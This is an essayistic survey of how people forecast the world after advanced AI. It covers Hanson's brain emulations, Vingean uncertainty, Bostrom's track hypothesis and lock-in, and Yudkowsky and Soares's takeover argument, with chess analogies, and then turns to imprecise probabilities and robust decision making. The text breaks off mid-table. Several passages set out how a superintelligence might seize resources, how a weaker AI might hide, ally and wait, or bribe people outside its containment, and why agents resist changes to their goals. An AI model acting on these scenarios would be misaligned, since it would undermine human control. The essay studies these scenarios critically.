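The economist Bryan Caplan accepted Hanson's assumptions about the technology but wrote on Econlib (2016) that his reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". His main objection, in another Econlib post, was that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that this can't be determined from any simple standard theory. Caplan expected people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

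Hanson answers that competition will select the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. He also argues that owning slaves brings little profit when free ems earn barely more than their running costs. But "best suited" could mean brilliant and ambitious, or it could mean docile, and the theory of competitive markets does not settle which. Much about em politics and family life depends on which traits are selected.

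The two economists also disagree about what happens to ordinary humans. Hanson expects most of them to retire comfortably on their investments, protected by the same institutions that keep the peace among ems. Caplan replied on Econlib that if ems are psychologically like humans, a small risk of conflict in each em generation becomes a very large one in each human generation, because ems live so fast. For example, if ems live through 1,000 years in each calendar year, and each of those years carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of conflict, the chance of a conflict within a single calendar year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent.

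The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic, since institutions that had kept the peace for five hundred em years would deserve some trust. Caplan thought the risk would rise as ems developed a separate identity. Both men apply familiar social science to the same premise but reach opposite conclusions about the question that would matter most to humans.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that the record of past forecasts supports Hanson's confidence. Hanson had cited Watkins, a writer who made predictions for the twentieth century, as an example of accurate foresight. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied that Watkins succeeded mostly when he predicted that people would have technology slightly beyond what already existed. Watkins wrongly expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear from the language.

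Others doubt that emulations will matter much. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* argues that they are not a competitive starting point for building superintelligence, and that investing in them would be worthwhile mainly if a global moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature. If ordinary AI arrives first, the argument about wages might still hold, because people can copy software of any kind, but the chapters on friendship and marriage would have much less basis.

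### Agents that copy, merge or redesign themselves

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that many critics of the book were really critics of social science, who thought physics and computer science could be used to learn something about the future but economics and sociology could not. One reader expected economics to describe extraterrestrials when people meet them, but did not expect extraterrestrials to form couples or take holidays. This seems a better way to divide the fields than the critics' way, because the laws of physics need no assumptions about what agents are like, economics needs a few, and psychology consists largely of facts about one species.

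A forecaster who applies the social sciences after the transition has to assume that theories fitted to humans also hold for agents that can copy, merge or redesign themselves. Copying is the easiest of these for economists to handle, because they already study goods that firms can reproduce at a known cost. It causes more trouble in politics, because if every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins the election. Hanson suggests weighting the votes of brain emulations by their speed.

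The merging of minds would upset most of what psychologists know about people, but firms already merge and split, and the law determines who inherits their debts. Sullivan pointed out in the posts of Finney and colleagues that Silicon Valley companies constantly dissolve and recombine. He imagined that human beings might one day dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income.

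Agents that can redesign themselves are the hardest case for this view. Economists usually take people's wants as given and predict how they will respond to prices, such as by buying less coffee if its price doubles. But an agent that can edit itself might remove its taste for coffee, and the theory doesn't predict what it would choose to want instead. Hanson avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can usefully redesign an em during the year or two he describes.

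Many of these predictions also require competition. In 1998 Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable after a singularity if there were several independent, competing agents, but he suspected there might not be. If a single agent controls all the hardware, no rival can undercut it by making cheaper copies, and the agent can set wages as it likes.

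## The view that outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. It is most useful to a forecaster when a single agent controls everything, which is also when theories of competition help least. It is named after Vinge because he stressed how hard it is to predict smarter minds, but the people who use the term reject the claim that nobody can know anything about such minds.

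Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, a blog post from 2008. A friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. If they had set out from a different house, they would have taken different turns and still arrived.

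### Moves and results in chess

Suppose Anna, the player from the copying argument, thinks that the program she is playing has four good moves and that each is equally likely. A standard measure of her uncertainty, called entropy, is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where each p is the probability of one possibility. With four moves at one in four each, this comes to 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask to find out the move.

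To forecast the result, she can use Elo ratings, the numbers that chess organisations use to rank players. If the program's rating is D points above hers, its expected score is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If Anna treats this as a 99 per cent chance that the program wins and a 1 per cent chance that she does, her uncertainty about the result is only about 0.08 bits. (If the 0.99 came instead from 98 wins and two draws in every hundred games, it would be about 0.14 bits.)

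If the program is stronger and the gap is 1,200 points, the uncertainty about the result falls to about 0.01 bits. Anna's uncertainty about the next move doesn't fall, and it may rise if the program finds moves she would never have considered.

Anna can expect to lose to the program without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. If a second opponent chose each move by rolling a die weighted according to her guesses about what the program would play, her forecast for the next move in any position would be the same against both opponents. But she would expect to lose to the program and beat the second opponent, because some of the moves she finds plausible are blunders she has failed to notice.

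Anna's forecasts can conflict in this way only because she can't work out all their consequences. With unlimited computing power, she could follow every game that her guesses allow, add up the results, and find that they imply far too many wins for her. She would then change her guesses. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give this explanation in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. On their account, a better player knows more about the vast space of possible games. If such a player makes a surprising move, Anna should suspect that it is better than she thought, whereas a surprising move chosen by rolling the die is probably just a bad one.

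But superhuman play isn't always mysterious. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could usually see why its moves were serious candidates. A commenter replied that go looks different, and that play gets stranger as you go from noughts and crosses to chess to go. If that trend continues, the real world should be more surprising than any board game.

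A LessWrong reader raised another objection in a comment on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but 1,000 tosses will almost certainly give close to 500 heads (between 469 and 531 about 95 per cent of the time), and coins are not intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat a predictable outcome from unpredictable steps as a sign of intelligence.

A forecast about an agent can hold despite surprises that would make a forecast about coin tosses wrong, but only if the agent exists and wants the predicted result. If roadworks close a street, the driver takes another one and still reaches the airport. But if a cheat turns over 100 of the tails, later tosses don't make up for it, and the final count stays about 100 heads too high.

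### Hard and easy predictions

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into "hard calls" and "easy calls". *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes two of their easy calls. A given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

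These easy calls work like the coins, because nearly all the possible paths lead to the same result. Another of the book's easy calls, that Stockfish (one of the strongest chess programs) will beat the reader, works like the driver. The book's main prediction, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, combines both kinds of prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want, just as aliens millions of years ago could not have predicted that humans would come to prefer ice cream to anything their ancestors ate. But they argue that almost anything it might want would be fatal for humans, which resembles the lottery, and that it would get what it wanted, which resembles Stockfish.

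Quirk objects that the analogy with physics suggests more confidence than the argument justifies. This seems right. People can be sure of the odds in a lottery because they can count the tickets, but nobody has a list of the goals that AI training might produce, let alone knows how often it would produce each one.

Easy calls can also fail. The book gives the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death. One such failure doesn't make these predictions worthless, since a forecaster who assigns a probability of 99 per cent to each of a hundred claims should expect to be wrong about one of them.

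### The track hypothesis

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom applied the same kind of reasoning to the whole world after a singularity. He argued that because people will create the first superintelligence, or perhaps become it, they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology would then let it reshape the world to suit those values. On this view, a forecaster should mostly try to work out what the superintelligence's creators will value.

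Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. The forecaster lists the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an end state, or "attractor", in which the world contains as much of that value as possible. Once events start on a track toward one of these end states, they continue until they reach it. If the value is pleasure, for example, the superintelligence will gradually rearrange all the matter it can reach into whatever produces the most pleasure.

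The hypothesis replaces an open-ended question with a list. Suppose a forecaster thinks five values are possible and equally likely. Her uncertainty about the end state is then log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, hardly more than Anna's uncertainty about one chess move. But this figure depends on the list being complete, and the forecaster has no good way to check that it is.

Some predictions would hold on almost every track. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This is plausible because an agent that wants as much as possible of nearly anything can use more matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?* that advanced species won't stay on their home planets forever while the stars burn off energy they could use. By contrast, Bostrom's prediction of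 economic rationality holds only on tracks where several agents compete.

Bostrom admitted that a forecaster could know the right track and still know little about the later world, because it may be hard to compute what maximises a given value. For example, someone who knows that a superintelligence will maximise pleasure doesn't know whether it will build trillions of small minds or a few enormous ones, or what those minds' pleasures would feel like.

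The weakest step in the hypothesis is the inference that a superintelligence will share its creators' values. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of turning the universe into park benches, but that it was hard to see why anyone would build one.

Later researchers thought that such mistakes would be much harder to avoid. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists as unsolved problems how to specify beneficial goals and how to make an agent reliably pursue the goals it is given. If engineers build a superintelligence before they solve these problems, the list of tracks must include many values that nobody holds, and it may be too long to be very useful.

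### Whether the later world could be stable

The track hypothesis also requires a superintelligence to keep its values for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that values could be preserved this long even without superintelligence. They assume only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

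Human institutions change partly because each generation understands the founders differently, and partly because the people who work for them have their own aims. An institution run by AI could store entire minds that hold the founding values and ask them to judge new cases. Error-correcting codes would keep the copies exact, and storing them in many places would let some survive any local disaster. If a system's values seemed to change as it learned, the institution could restart the original version and ask for its opinion.

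The institution could also make decisions by majority vote. Suppose that each of three AI systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted from the founding values. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them have drifted, and the probability of this is

$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99+0.01^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03 per cent. Voting would not help if one experience changed all three systems in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from such experiences. In the extreme case, it might have to halt progress in philosophy.

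Enemies would be another danger, but the argument assumes an institution that starts with unchallenged military and economic power. Such an institution could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or weapons of mass destruction. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

If this argument is right, the world after the transition could be more predictable than the transition itself. *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as an event that sharply reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This reduction would mostly help people living after lock-in, since a forecaster today would still have 2.3 bits of uncertainty about which of the five values in the example will win.

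Lock-in would still let today's forecaster expect the values that rule a century after the transition to rule ten thousand years after it, so her forecast would not get worse as she looked further ahead. Without lock-in, those values would have another chance to change each century.

The argument requires institutions to be extremely reliable. An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its chance of collapsing in any one year is no more than about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give good reasons why many familiar causes of collapse might disappear, but even a very small risk from causes they have not considered could exceed this limit.

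In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, wrote that the discussion of lock-in in his essays on the importance of this century was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly supplies one, but it mostly argues that lock-in is feasible and barely addresses how likely people are to choose it. It also relies on engineers learning to give AI systems the values they intend. If they never do, AI systems with other values may end up in charge, and today's forecaster would know even less about which values those will be.

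### Approving a successor

A person who builds an agent more capable than herself has to decide whether to switch it on without knowing exactly what it will do. An AI system that designs its own successor has the same problem. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a system can't evaluate a smarter successor by checking what the successor would do in every situation, for the reason given in the copying argument.

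The alternative is to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, expresses this as a rule that the successor's actions should appear only "inside quantifiers", which means within phrases such as "for every action". Suppose Anna writes a chess program that plays a move only after checking that the move won't let an opponent capture its queen on the next turn. She can't say what the program will play on move 20. But if the check works, she can prove that

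$$\forall m\,\big(\text{the program plays } m \;\rightarrow\; m \text{ is safe for the queen}\big).$$

To reach this conclusion she has to understand the check, but not the rest of the program.

A more general agent might instead check each action by looking for a proof that it is safe. The parent could trust its successor's proofs if it could show that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult. If a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", then it can prove P. A system that assumed this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

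The parent could avoid this problem by building a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation could prove less than the one before, which would work against self-improvement. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models but admit that practical agents would have to rely on probabilities as well as proofs.

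Using probabilities leads to a problem called logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the mechanism is too complicated to follow in her head. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that people know all the logical consequences of what they believe. Similarly, the rules of chess and the chess program's code determine which moves the program will play, but Anna can't do the calculation.

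Logical induction, which researchers at the same institute proposed in 2016, assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. It treats a claim's probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim turns out to be true. Many simple programs trade these tickets, each looking for a pattern to exploit. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

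If the traders can find no pattern in the digits of pi that nobody has yet computed, tickets that pay $1 if a given digit is a 7 should eventually sell for about 10 cents. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could profit steadily by selling them.

Logical induction shows that beliefs about unfinished computations can follow sensible rules. But it needs far too much computing power to be practical, and its guarantees apply to the long run, so they give little assurance that a particular forecast will be right.

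Vingean reflection has a different practical limit. Anna could prove something about her program because she had written the check herself. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that engineers produce today's AI systems by automatically adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, without understanding how the resulting systems work. Nobody yet knows how to write a proof like Anna's for such a system.

### When nobody knows the goal

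Vingean uncertainty depends on knowing what the agent wants. Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that her opponent is trying to win and that it is trying to lose, and that in each case it would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Her credence that it will win is

$$0.5\times 0.99+0.5\times 0.01=0.5,$$

so her uncertainty about the result is a full bit, compared with 0.08 before. A stronger program would not help her. However capable an agent becomes, a forecaster can't be much surer of what it will achieve than she is of what it wants.

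Defenders of the view reply that some predictions hold for almost any goal. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine might recognise a cable that carries power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Soares and Fallenstein argue that more resources help agents achieve nearly all goals, so most superintelligent agents would have reason to take resources that people are using. The 2025 book can therefore treat human extinction as easy to predict while treating the AI's tastes as hard to predict.

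In 1998 Nielsen gave some reasons to doubt that very intelligent agents would seek control. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He also pointed out that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, because they dominate in different ways, and that superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche people don't need. Whether an agent would seek control also depends on how much its goal requires. An agent that wants as many proofs as possible could use all of the Sun's energy, but one that wants to prove a single theorem and then stop has little use for it.

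It is also unclear how to get from "nearly all goals" to a probability, because companies don't choose their AI systems' goals at random and they try to make the systems helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training often produces something the trainers didn't intend, and they compare this to evolution producing creatures that love ice cream. Quirk mostly accepts this but is less persuaded that a superintelligence would certainly refuse to serve its creators or decide to defeat humanity. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise treats the difficulty of alignment as a question the book does not settle.

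### When the agent is inconsistent

A forecaster can also go wrong by treating an agent as more consistent than it is. Even a chess program may aim at something slightly different from winning. Stockfish chooses moves that would work best against a perfect opponent. According to a commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a LessWrong post about handicap games, when Stockfish is losing an endgame to a weak player, its king often runs away to delay checkmate as long as possible. This makes the win easier for the weak player, who might never find the checkmate if the king stayed to defend.

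Stockfish's skill is also uneven. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them. A person can easily see that the game is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until the game gets close to fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, when the rules allow a draw.

A more serious problem is that an agent's goals may change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems do the same, new experiences might change their values. A forecaster who knew an agent's goals perfectly at the start would then predict the wrong outcome.

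Soares and Fallenstein think agents have a default incentive to preserve their own preferences. An agent that wants to build bridges can foresee that it will build fewer of them if it comes to prefer tunnels, so it has a reason to prevent that change. This argument is convincing for an agent that has settled goals and plans far ahead. It gives less reason to expect stable preferences in an agent that is still working out what it wants, or one that doesn't notice it is changing.

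### When there is no clear winner

Anna could predict the result of her game because her opponent was much better than she was. Two programs of equal strength have the same expected score, however strong they are. If several superintelligences compete, a forecaster therefore can't use Vingean uncertainty to predict which one will win.

A better player can also lose if it starts with too little material. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur whose rating was probably about 1,100 describes easily beating Stockfish, which started without its queen, by trading pieces whenever possible. In the usual points system, the amateur began with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30. After both sides traded off their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, so the amateur's advantage grew from 30 per cent to 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

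*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar argument about AlphaZero, concluding that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence". The post puts the program's rating at about 3,500 and estimates that it would play at about 1,500 without its queen, in which case a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily.

Later results suggest that this estimate was much too low. LeelaQueenOdds is a chess program trained to play without a queen against opponents who make human mistakes. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that in fast games, with five minutes per player plus three seconds a move, it would outscore a typical player rated 2,300 but a typical player rated 2,400 would outscore it. This puts the program about 850 points above the earlier estimate for AlphaZero. Fast games probably favour the computer, so the figures aren't strictly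 comparable.

These results give some support to both sides. A large enough material advantage does beat superior skill, but experienced players badly misjudged how large it had to be, and they found this out only after someone built a program for the purpose. There is much less evidence about how big a lead would protect humanity from a more capable AI.

The real world may also limit the value of intelligence in a way that chess doesn't. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the objection that prediction errors build up over time and that an agent needs exponentially more resources to consider all the possibilities, so extra intelligence would bring only limited benefits past a certain point. For example, even a genius with an excellent computer can't say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today.

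This objection is a good reason to doubt elaborate long-term plans. But an agent doesn't always need to predict far ahead, because it can respond to events. The driver on the way to the airport did not foresee the roadworks but still got there. The objection is strongest in contests where a single mistake is decisive and there is no time to recover.

Several commenters on the handicap experiment replied that chess is a poor model of a conflict between humans and AI. A chess player has to start with the pieces on the board, while an agent with few resources could hide, make alliances and wait until it was stronger. A fast agent could also make a thousand moves in the time a person takes to make one. Another commenter countered that an AI still needs electricity and computers, and that it can't easily use its intelligence to stop a missile already flying towards its data centre.

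The forecaster may also be wrong about the rules of the contest. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a competent adult can be sure of a draw at noughts and crosses only if the opponent is confined to the board. An opponent with internet access could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face.

Together, these arguments make it fairly easy to predict who would win an all-out conflict between humans and a far more capable agent that already had ample resources. They are much less useful for predicting the outcome if the agent is only slightly more capable or depends on human power stations.

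### Yudkowsky's position in 1998

Yudkowsky had earlier been much more sceptical about describing the later world. In his comment on Vinge's idea, which Hanson published alongside Bostrom's, he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that people's expectations about the future come from evolution, everyday physics and the ways mortals compete, and that none of these would survive. He wasn't even sure that the later world would contain limited resources or more than one agent.

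He also proposed that anyone arguing about that world must be able to program the argument into an AI with no built-in assumptions. This test is demanding, but some claims might pass it, such as the claim that most goals are easier to achieve with more energy, which requires few assumptions about what agents are like. Many more are needed to claim that rulers will want people to respect them.

In 1998, Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to end human civilisation and imagined it turning the Earth and Sun into computing elements. But he also expected superintelligent beings to be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. He thought it was a very bad idea to program an AI with arbitrary goals. On that view, people could not predict what a superintelligence would aim for unless they already knew what was truly good.

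Bostrom took the opposite position, writing that it is a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and adopt some worthier goal. Yudkowsky now agrees with him. Quirk quotes a passage from the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares list some of the more than a hundred hopes that people have put to them. The list includes "Won't it get more moral as it gets smarter?", a hope they do not share.

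## The view that plans should not rest on a single probability

The fourth view is that nobody has good enough evidence to assign a single probability to each outcome beyond the transition and pick the plan with the best average result. People still have to decide what to do before anyone builds a superintelligence, even if they can't agree on what it would want. On this view, someone planning under deep uncertainty should look for a plan that works tolerably well across the whole range of probabilities that the evidence allows. This approach is compatible with Vingean uncertainty, since someone might be sure that a superintelligence would get what it wanted but have no single probability for what that would be.

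### Where the probabilities come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar cases in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these cases provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. They accept that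 this is a matter of degree, since no event is exactly like any earlier one.

A forecaster can use a theory to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend this relationship to large asteroids, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

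In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

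A good track record on other questions would not show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event on their list, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that the other, who is the better forecaster, would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of the higher score under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts.

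That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and the luck of which questions each one gets affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than most people will answer in a lifetime.

These arguments give good reason not to treat any published probability of extinction as a measurement, but they don't show that the true risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They mostly set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom.

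A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, so that claim needs evidence too. I think the reader is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's appeal to the burden of proof concerns when governments may legitimately coerce people, and someone could accept it while believing that extinction is quite likely.

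### Using a range of probabilities

A forecaster who finds the evidence too weak for a single probability can use an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities. She might say that the chance of some disaster is between 0.25 and 12 per cent and decline to be more exact.

Such a range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose the disaster would cost 1 trillion dollars and a policy would halve its probability. The policy saves 1.25 billion dollars in expectation if the probability is 0.25 per cent, and 60 billion if it is 12 per cent. It is therefore worth buying at every probability in her range if it costs 1 billion, and at none of them if it costs 100 billion. She needs a better estimate or some other way to choose only if the price is between 1.25 and 60 billion.

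A planner who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one still has to guess the ends of the range. Giving exact values for them does little harm when moving them slightly would not change the decision.

A more serious problem is that new evidence can widen the range. Suppose someone starts with a range of 1 to 50 per cent for a claim, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Updating each end by Bayes' rule gives a new range of about 9 to 91 per cent. The evidence is useful, but it has widened the range from 49 percentage points to about 82.

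Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point in a footnote. The scoring rules that forecasting competitions use reward people for reporting their true belief, but the theory assumes that this belief is a single number. Someone who thinks 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent equally reasonable will do best to report the average, about 5 per cent. A policymaker who sees only that figure can't tell how unsure the forecaster was.

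### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes that would follow. He called human extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He thought that people who argue about AI for long enough will become pessimistic, because it is easier to describe everything going wrong than to describe how a complicated society would keep working. He concluded that we should go ahead with developing AI.

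Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), describes the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, and it would be strange to find this reassuring.

Alexander considered several readings of Cowen's argument. One was that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the chance that the next one will is close to zero. But new species of early humans have several times replaced the less intelligent species they came from, and someone who starts from those cases will put the chance close to 100 per cent. Choosing between these estimates requires an argument about which cases resemble AI, and Alexander complained that Cowen gave none.

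Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and therefore has a 1 per cent chance. As with the fifty kinds of government, that figure depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Thinking of another hundred reasons for aliens to visit wouldn't make the starship any safer.

Cowen's remark about how easily people can describe destruction is a fair warning about vivid stories. But his reason was that destroying is easier than creating, and if that is true, destruction may also be more likely.

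A more charitable version of the argument is that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of stopping AI either. The unforeseeable effects on each side might then cancel out, so the decision would rest on the benefits of the next few years. However, they cancel out only if good and bad surprises balance equally well whether people go ahead or stop. That is a fairly precise claim about the future, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the future is unknowable. People can also usually reverse a decision to wait, but not extinction.

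Alexander put his own probability of extinction from AI at 33 per cent and wanted to know Cowen's. He added that anyone totally uncertain about a statement such as "bloxors are greeblic" should give it 50 per cent. This rule has the same defect as counting futures. If every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plomish or vant, someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give each possibility 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent.

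Cowen has since made large claims about AI himself. The subtitle of Cowen and Balwit (2025), *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, predicts "a crisis about what it is to be a person". This is compatible with his earlier essay, since someone can expect enormous change without knowing how it will turn out.

He has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that most of the investment advice such people had given him was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and had paid off. Someone who expects AI companies to make a lot of money before a disaster has good reason to buy their shares, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

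### Whether every choice implies a probability

There is a stronger argument for demanding a number than the example of the bloxors. A government that refuses to spend 1 billion dollars to halve the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster acts as though that chance is below 0.2 per cent. Its officials may say they have no probability in mind, but a Bayesian will reply that they have used one anyway and would do better to state it and check whether they believe it.

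Theorems in decision theory show that if a person's choices fit together in certain ways, she behaves as if she were maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. But the theorems don't determine which probabilities she should have. Two people could assign the same event probabilities of 0.1 per cent and 30 per cent, and both could act consistently.

The reply is that a choice usually implies only a range of probabilities. The officials' refusal fits any probability from zero to 0.2 per cent, and it implies even that range only if they care solely about expected money. Working backwards from a decision to a probability also gives no reason to think the decision was good.

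The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that people with imprecise credences can also make choices that look foolish. Suppose Anna's range for some claim is 30 to 80 per cent. Someone offers her a bet in which she loses 10 dollars if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false, and then a second bet with the results reversed. Each bet is good at some probabilities in her range and bad at others, so she seems free to refuse both. But if she took both, she would certainly gain 5 dollars.

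Anna can avoid this by thinking about the two bets together. That is harder when different officials make the decisions years apart. A single agreed probability would keep those officials consistent, but how much that consistency helps depends on how inaccurate the probability is.

A Bayesian can also deal with doubts about her models by averaging their estimates. If she gives equal weight to a model that puts the risk at 1 per cent and another that puts it at 20 per cent, her overall probability is 10.5 per cent. This is a sensible way to reach a decision that can't wait, but someone with different weights would get a different answer. When there is time to learn which model is better, a plan that allows for learning may beat the one that looks best at 10.5 per cent. A careful Bayesian would include the value of learning in her calculation, so in practice the two sides will often recommend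 the same plan.

### How robust decision making works

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this. It has roughly five steps:

1. The planners agree on what they want to achieve and list the plans they are considering.
2. They build a computer model of how well a plan would do under given assumptions, and vary those assumptions to produce hundreds or thousands of futures.
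3. They run every plan through every future.
4. They look at the futures where a plan fails and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They revise the plan to prevent those failures, often by adding a step to take only if some warning sign appears, and then run it again.

Suppose a government wants to know whether its unemployment insurance would survive the transition. Its planners build a model with three uncertain inputs: how fast people lose jobs, how fast new jobs appear, and how much tax the government collects. Combining ten values for each input gives 1,000 possible futures. The scheme runs out of money in 230 of them, nearly all of which are futures where people lose jobs quickly while most tax revenue still comes from wages. The planners therefore add a tax on company profits that rises when wages fall, and the revised scheme fails in only 60 futures.

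The 1,000 futures are combinations that the planners chose to test, and nobody has claimed that they are equally likely, so failing in 6 per cent of them does not mean that the revised scheme has a 6 per cent chance of failing. The planners use probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be worth its cost.

### A worked example

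The calculation fits in a small table if we consider only two futures. In the gradual future, AI replaces workers over several decades. In the explosive future, it replaces most of them within two or three years. Under Plan A, the government keeps the present insurance scheme. Under Plan B, it starts paying every adult a basic income now. Under Plan C, the staged plan, it keeps the present scheme but builds the system for paying a basic income, and switches that system on if unemployment passes 12 per cent.

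The planners score each plan in each future and calculate its regret, which is how far its score falls below the best plan's score in that future.

| Plan | Score if gradual | Score if explosive | Regret if gradual | Regret if explosive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
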